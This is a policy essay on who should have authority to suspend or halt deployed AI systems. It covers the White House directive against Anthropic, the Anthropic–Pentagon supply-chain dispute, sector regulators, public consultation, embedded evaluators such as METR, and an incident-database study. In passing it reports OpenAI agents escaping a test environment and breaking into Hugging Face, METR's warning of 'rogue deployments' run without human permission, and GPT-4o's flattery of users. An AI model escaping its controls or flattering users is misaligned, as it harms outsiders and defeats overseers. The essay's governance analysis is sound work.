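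Besides unfairness to developers, the Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret rules to give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the opposition. He could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. The Center presents these abuses as hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could readily detect them.

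Anthropic's position is closer to the administration's than the dispute suggests. Days before the directive, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a frontier model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. After the models returned, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores techniques on how much they add to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill and effort they need, and how easily others could find them. With such a scale, both sides could have argued from the same criteria in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. But if the government used the scale to decide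 when to intervene, the companies facing intervention would have written much of the test.

### Whether executive discretion can last

The legal power behind the directive comes from a 2018 export-control statute that has survived two changes of president and could well outlast this administration. But a court could rule that the statute does not cover remote access to a model, and Congress could amend it.

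Policy on using such powers changes much faster. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He also dropped a Biden rule that had put model weights on the export-control list. In June 2026, he signed an order that assigned some of the same tasks as Biden's, and his Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. The next president could reverse course again by signing a new order.

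The executive's own interests also make this power less reliable. An administration that wants American companies to lead in AI has reason to end a suspension early. Rozenshtein notes that a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. Anthropic also had reason to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. When it announced Fable's return, it promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Anthropic presented these as an extension of earlier cooperation. Still, an official who alone decides when a company's main product returns is in a strong position to ask for things unrelated to the fault.

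Since July, the administration has made its arrangements more regular but has not made them public. It finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On August 4, officials presented the framework to representatives of more than ten companies at the White House. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators had written beforehand to ask for the criteria and the grounds for the order against Anthropic. In the same article, Jessica Ji of CSET describes a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

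The framework exempts open-weight models for now, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares smaller developers a review, but review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them.

Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

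No single official is in charge of it either. Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead the work jointly, according to 高. Their successors could change the rules or stop applying them, and people outside the government might not notice.

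## The case for deployers, sector regulators and affected people

Developers, licensing authorities and security agencies work at some distance from the places where people use an AI system. The same model can summarise meetings in an office, where a mistake might waste ten minutes, and rank patients with chest pain in a hospital, where a mistake could kill someone. Some people therefore argue that the organisation using a system should make the decisions about it, under the regulator that already supervises its sector. Others want a binding say for the people it affects, including patients who never chose the system and may not know it exists.

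The hospital group in the triage case knows how many nurses are on duty and what would happen if the agent went offline at three in the morning. A health regulator knows how much error doctors tolerate in other equipment, and it can restrict one use of a model without taking the model away from everyone, as happened to Fable in June. Sector rules can also outlast any particular model, since a hospital owes its patients the same care whichever version it runs.

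Some dangers don't belong to any one sector, though. No health or banking regulator would have been responsible for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The argument for deployers therefore applies only to particular uses of a model, and someone else would have to deal with dangers the model poses wherever it is used.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

The Pentagon and Anthropic have clashed over whether a supplier may restrict how a deployer uses its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms of use that let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.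 In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The Pentagon argued that the law limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. His officials feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. They pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told them that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026) made the deployer's case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a military that depends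 on a model cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic based its two limits on what it knew about the model. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

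Each side had a good point about the other. If the law has not caught up with a technology, a promise to use it lawfully rules out very little. But a private contract is a poor way to limit how far a state may watch its citizens, because the company can change the terms at renewal and the citizens have no part in the negotiation.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws that let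 the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might subvert its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under one of the laws. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

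She also found that once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. To change the model, the company had to train a new one, which the military and its cloud suppliers would test before using. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic had some formal authority over how the military used Claude, but the military had the real authority.

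On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, under the other law, which dates from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says this law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product so that it may refuse to function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off-switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber".

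That answer is the Pentagon's best argument, because a deployer controls its copy of a model only while the copy is worth using, and then it needs the supplier again. But that dependence is a reason to buy from another supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without a designation. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

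On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

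The dispute supports a deployer's right to reject a supplier's terms and leave, but offers much less support for a right to penalise a supplier that won't change them. The case is also unusual because no sector regulator oversees the Pentagon as a health regulator oversees a hospital.

### What deployers cannot see

The Pentagon could at least test each new version of Claude before using it. Even so, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A group of six hospitals has far less money and expertise, and it gets the model through a software firm that does not own it either.

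*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains why an off-switch does not make up for this. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The paper's medical example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient, but someone has to follow the tool's results over weeks to notice that it has slowly become less accurate. That work may fall to a safety officer or to the developer, and each may need information that the other holds. An organisation that gives its staff responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

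In the triage case, the hospitals know which patients turned out to have had heart attacks, the software firm has the agent's logs from all its customers, and the model developer knows what changed between versions. It might take evidence from all three to establish that the new version ranks older patients too low, and why.

One reply is that a sector regulator could demand evidence that a hospital cannot. Perez proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. European bank supervisors already have a similar right. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let them inspect technology companies that many banks depend on, and penalise those that withhold information. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of a service if its supplier leaves a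 serious risk unaddressed. A health regulator with the same powers could see the developer's test results and make every hospital in the country suspend the agent, without needing the power to withdraw the model itself.

This depends on the sector bringing in enough revenue to justify the trouble to the developer. Banks spend enough on cloud computing to keep Amazon and Microsoft interested, but a frontier developer might forbid medical uses rather than open its records to a health regulator in every country. Regulators would also have to share what they learned, or the developer would have to answer the same questions separately for hospitals, banks and power companies.

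Sector rules can also go unenforced. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, cites research on England's National Health Service, whose safety standards already divide responsibility between suppliers and hospitals. Only 25.6% of the digital technologies in use were fully assured under those standards. Cockburn wants suppliers and deployers to map out explicitly who is responsible for what, in line with who can technically change what.

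### Being consulted, contesting a decision, deciding about the system

Deployers' interests can differ from those of the people their systems affect. A hospital group that has saved money on triage nurses may tolerate more missed heart attacks than its patients would, so some people want patients to have a say.

Patients would hold decision rights over an AI system only if they or their representatives could restrict it, suspend it or refuse to let it return to use. A company can consult patients and still ignore their views. A patient who can contest a decision may get it explained or reversed, but the system carries on as before for everyone else. Existing AI law mostly gives people ways to complain about or contest decisions.

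| Right | Who can use it | What it provides | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has breached the Act | A complaint that the market surveillance authority must take into account | A right to have the system stopped |
| EU AI Act, art. 86 | A person significantly affected by a deployer's decision based on certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A right to a different decision |
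| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | A consumer refused, for example, a job, a loan or health care | A chance to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible | An appeal where delay could endanger the consumer; any change for other people |

Suppose a man of 70 with chest pain waits four hours because the agent ranked him too low. Colorado's exception for dangerous delays would probably rule out an appeal while he waited. Under article 86 he could later learn that the agent had used the nurse's notes and his vital signs. But an explanation of his own case would not show him that the agent generally ranks older patients too low. Individual rights work better in lending and hiring, where a person has time to object and a reversal still helps.

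The Colorado right was also fragile, since legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. In Europe, article 86 will probably do little until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

Complaints could have more effect if the body that hears them could act on patterns across cases. Cockburn suggests specialised bodies, modelled on employment tribunals, that have their own technical experts and can demand documents. They could order a company to pay damages and to correct a system or stop using it, so the man's complaint might also protect later patients.

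German employees already have a binding say over some technology through the works councils they elect. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. This right has lasted through many changes of software because it is tied to the workplace rather than to a product. A similar right would be harder to create for emergency patients because they have no membership list, hold no elections, and mostly do not know in advance that they will be patients.

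### Asking the public what a model should do

Developers have tried to consult the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The participants, chosen to reflect the US adult population, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups and turned them into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

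In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. In tests, the two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can help design a model without making it less useful.

The exercise gave its participants no lasting authority, however. The model was for research, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's version. Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, comparing the views of more than 1,000 people with its own rules for model behaviour. It adopted some of the suggested changes and declined others. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided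 which answers to use.

### A board whose decisions bind the company

Meta has gone further, though for social media posts rather than AI models. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, consists of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta pays for the board through a trust whose money it cannot take back. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but it does not have to adopt them.

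By the end of 2021, users had sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals. It had decided 20 cases and overruled Meta in 14 of them. These figures suggest that the board is willing to disagree with the company that created it but settles only a tiny fraction of the disputes.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but it can only make recommendations about accounts and policy. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced an end to its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes.

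A similar board for the triage agent could order that one patient be moved up the queue, while the hospital kept using the model that had ranked her wrongly. To protect other patients, the board would need binding authority over the model version or the agent's permitted uses, which is roughly the kind of decision Meta kept for itself.

### Influence without a right: GPT-4o

OpenAI's users got the company to reverse its removal of a whole model, at least for a while. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users had built their work around GPT-4o or grown attached to its manner, and they complained loudly. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers.

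On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The only change in their position since August was how much OpenAI would lose if they left.

A right for users to keep the model would have had problems too. Some people were fond of GPT-4o because it was warm and agreeable, but that manner also worried OpenAI, which had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users. Several families have sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged relatives who killed themselves. The users who wanted the model back were not the people it had harmed most, and a majority vote could have kept it running despite the harm to a vulnerable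 few. Guaranteed notice before withdrawal would have been safer, although a hospital would need far more than two weeks.

### Competence, representation and speed

Much of what needs deciding about AI systems is how to weigh one harm against another, and lay people can help with that even though they would be bad at reading an agent's logs. In 2019 researchers in Manchester, working with the UK's data protection regulator, convened two juries of 18 members of the public. Over five days the jurors heard from experts and considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave more weight to explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. These distinctions were sensible, and a single rule written by a developer might well have missed them. A panel for the triage agent could similarly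 set the acceptable error rate and leave measuring it to the hospital's safety staff.

The harder objection is that the people who complain are rarely typical of those affected, as GPT-4o's defenders showed. Choosing panel members by lot partly avoids this problem. But a representative panel may outvote the minority that bears most of the risk, so the hospital group might reserve seats for older patients, or require their agreement before it accepts a higher error rate for them. Members would also need paid time and advice from someone who doesn't work for the software firm.

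Such a panel would be too slow to stop a faulty agent in an emergency, since even the Oversight Board's fast procedure takes from 48 hours to 30 days. The panel wouldn't need to act that quickly if the physician on duty could suspend the agent at once and the panel decided only the terms for its return. Because a long suspension can also hurt patients, the panel would have to agree on most of those terms beforehand.

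## The case for bodies outside both the firm and its government

A panel of patients could decide how many errors a triage agent may make, but someone has to measure the errors before the panel can judge whether a halted agent is fit to return. The software firm loses revenue while the agent is off, and a health minister may want it back before an election. Some people therefore argue that neither companies nor governments should make the final decision.

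Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but that leaving technical standards to industry lets private companies make choices about values that should belong to democratically accountable officials. An outside body might know nearly as much as a developer without depending on the developer's sales. In practice, though, its authority has to come from governments, the companies, or both. The main designs give outside bodies quite different rights, and hardly any include the right to switch a model off.

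| Design | What the outside body could do | Who could suspend a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Write requirements for developers and check that they meet them | The government, by suspending the model's registration |
| Opt-in certification | Audit a developer, certify it, and withdraw the certificate | Nobody, under the scheme itself |
| Industry standards body | See models before release; coordinate a slowdown | The developer, at least while the scheme is voluntary |
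| Embedded evaluators | See most of what employees see; publish conclusions | The developer |
| International certification | Inspect and certify countries | Each country's own regulator |

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a regulatory market in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private companies to bring them about. Each AI developer would choose one of these companies as its regulator and have to meet the requirements that company writes. One outcome might be that a non-state group is no more likely to make a biological weapon with a model's help than with existing tools.

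In a regulatory market, the government might require that the triage agent miss no more heart attacks than experienced nurses do. The private regulator would then decide how many past cases to test it on and how often to repeat the tests. The FRONTIER Act would also license private verifiers, but they would assess a framework that the developer had written.

Having private regulators meet a government target works only if someone can measure the outcome. Hadfield acknowledges that evaluators lack an established science for assessing AI risks and that tests in which experts attack a model are largely improvised. Hospitals can count missed heart attacks, but nobody can count the bioweapons that a model might have helped someone make. Two regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to have met the target.

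Hadfield leaves the power to halt a model with the state, through a separate registration system she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them and tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested them and what risks they knew about. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the affected models.

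If software checked a model's registration every time a customer used it, the suspension would take effect very quickly, but it could also switch off the triage agent in the middle of a shift. Registration also helps little with a model that a developer uses only internally, because no customer checks it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw that protection if the developer broke the rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored such breaches.

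A developer that lost its certificate would face ordinary lawsuits again, but its models would keep running. The threat of losing it might persuade a company to improve its safeguards over several months, but would be of little use when an agent escaped. The protection Ball proposes does exclude harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as when a model escapes its test environment and attacks outsiders. OpenAI therefore could not have used a certificate to avoid a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The people who would lose most are those harmed by a customer's misuse, who could no longer sue the developer even though they had never opted in.

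Connecticut plans to run a private verification pilot for up to five organisations from 2027 to 2030. It may provide the first evidence of whether verifiers compete by finding more faults or by overlooking them, but a temporary pilot does not create a lasting right. Even Hadfield and Freedman, who support a private market, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that some parts of governance require a government.

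### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

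The idea's early supporters included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of two other technology companies, Block and Box (Fortune, 2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Bessent's involvement. The accord the White House announced in September instead had each company hire its own auditor.

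Stockbrokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them. Hassabis's proposed body would start with much less power, because developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and could choose what to show it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's preference for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it was set up.

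Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that a shared body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. This is hard for individual developers because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could cause legal trouble. A federally supervised go-between would reduce that risk, and it would weaken the excuse that being the only careful company is too great a competitive disadvantage.

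But American law may prevent such a body from making the final decision. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought it probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a firm out of business without that review. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a standards body with compulsory membership could publish a finding that a developer was unfit, but a federal agency would need the chance to overrule it before the expulsion took effect.

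FINRA's record is mixed. Its inspectors and those of its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, so industry funding can hardly be the whole explanation. The small number of frontier AI firms is a more serious obstacle to copying FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and could lose any one of them without much harm. A body for frontier AI might have five or six members, and a threat by one to leave would put its budget and purpose at risk.

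### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting such evaluators.

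Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

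Placing an outside evaluator inside the firm does more than any of the other designs to solve Aghion and Tirole's problem of the superior who knows too little, because the evaluator can read the logs and hear what worries the staff. OpenAI employees reportedly raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in there, and an evaluator on site would have given them someone to tell outside the chain of command.

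METR's first publications after it started work show that it will disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator anxious to please the company could easily have left out.

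METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is less encouraging. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post, which is much broader than the narrow categories announced in October. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But outsiders can't check the conclusions against the evidence, and METR reports that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations.

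METR had worked under looser terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any of the four could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

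Even so, METR's pilot found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. METR had identified roughly the right danger, but it had no power to make any company act on its warning.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post by SE Gyges (2026), argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for auditing accountants.

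The disagreement over the early warning threshold is some evidence that METR is not too close to the company it evaluates, but METR still has no authority over that company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors belong to public agencies that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, so that a company could no longer remove them when it disliked a report. To affect a running model, the evaluators would also need a way to refer it to someone who can suspend it, such as the 72-hour referral to the Commerce Secretary in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

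### Who pays the overseer and who chooses it

An overseer that a company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the company has a reason to look for a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) compared that system with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more honestly, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

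This is good evidence that the terms of appointment can change what an auditor reports. The same result may be harder to get with AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so rechecking would expose fewer lenient evaluators.

Anthropic has proposed something similar to the Gujarat reform. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's policy framework would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would rate and assign evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Such a system has proved hard to introduce in finance. Before the 2008 crash, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities and could take their business elsewhere. In 2010, Congress asked the SEC to study assigning agencies to issuers,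 but the SEC never adopted such a system.

Ball tries to deter developers from shopping for lenient regulators through a shared penalty. If a lax private regulator let one developer cause a major disaster, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence, and every other developer it had certified would lose legal protection too. Careful companies would therefore avoid lax regulators. But a company that thinks a disaster unlikely may still prefer the cheapest audit. And the commission might be very reluctant to revoke a licence, because there are so few frontier developers that doing so could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and wants it reserved for serious misconduct.

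Outside bodies can depend on companies for access as well as money. Ball suggests limiting the proportion of a private regulator's staff who come from the industry and making those staff sell their shares in it. Neither rule would have helped METR in its pilot, because METR needed the companies to give it access. Only a legal right to enter would remove that dependence.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

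A national regulator can be as biased as a company, especially towards its own country's developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization to check national regulators. It would certify countries, not companies or models, for meeting international standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan draws on the international bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

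In the hospital case, the health regulator would keep its power to suspend the triage agent. The international organisation would check whether the country had a competent regulator with adequate rules, and could withdraw the country's certificate if it didn't. Withdrawing a certificate is too slow and too broad a response to a single faulty system, but the possibility could make national powers more durable, because a new government that quietly stopped enforcing its AI law would risk losing access to foreign markets.

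Ball objects that there is no path to such a regime while the United States and China compete over AI and international institutions are weakening. He argues that countries have a right to choose how they use the technology, and that policing even minimal limits might require surveillance of AI use worldwide. He would build domestic institutions first, in a form that other countries could copy. Trager and colleagues' plan partly meets his objections, because a country can stay out of the organisation and not take its orders, although it would lose trade.

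That pressure works better on small countries than on large ones. The Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering body that partly inspired the plan, puts countries with weak controls on public lists that make banks wary of them. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but it has never listed the country. An AI organisation would be similarly tempted to spare the two countries whose developers matter most.

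Interest in international coordination grew in 2026. Perez notes that in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control how fast automated AI research develops. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, and he credits the White House with steps towards a US-China hotline for reporting incidents. These proposals mostly concern how fast companies build new models, and Perez points out that they do not settle who could halt a model already in use.

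Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. That would remove one of the main rewards in Trager and colleagues' plan, since China would have less reason to seek a certificate if it still couldn't buy the chips.

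## Whether the holder can see the danger and stop the system

A right to suspend an AI system is of little use if its holder learns of the danger too late or cannot switch the system off. Supporters of developer control say that only the developer has both the evidence of danger and the means to stop the system. Supporters of public control reply that the means usually exist, but no one outside the company has the authority to demand their use. Perez tested whether the means or the authority is more often missing by studying what happened when AI systems caused harm.

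### What stopped harmful systems, and what was missing

The study uses the AI Incident Database, a non-profit group's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. Each model coded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

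Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80%. Companies made 110 of the 241 stops. In 76 of those, the company made a decision such as withdrawing a product, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. In the other 34, a platform or cloud provider cut off a service. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, so public bodies stopped harmful systems about as often as companies did. Only 32 stops came from an automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

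In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 126 lacked the necessary technology and 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, for years after researchers had documented its racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it.

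| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| *By type of harm* | | |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| *By autonomy of the system* | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, where technology was usually the missing element. But the agentic group is small, and 23 of its 30 technical gaps involve vehicles or robots. Only six involve software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the triage agent.

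The technology to notice the danger was also often missing. A Tesla on Autopilot had brakes, but it drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. The triage agent would probably have the same weakness, since an off-switch is easy to build but a monitor that notices the agent ranking older patients too low is much harder.

### How far to trust the figures

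The database contains only reported incidents. A company that stops a system before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news, so 80% is not the overall rate at which harmful AI goes unstopped.

The study's definition of a stop is also strict. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop because the harm was already complete. The study therefore understates how often someone took a harmful system out of use, which matters a great deal when deciding who should be able to withdraw one.

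The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez decided many of the hard cases himself. He set the rules for settling disagreements after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

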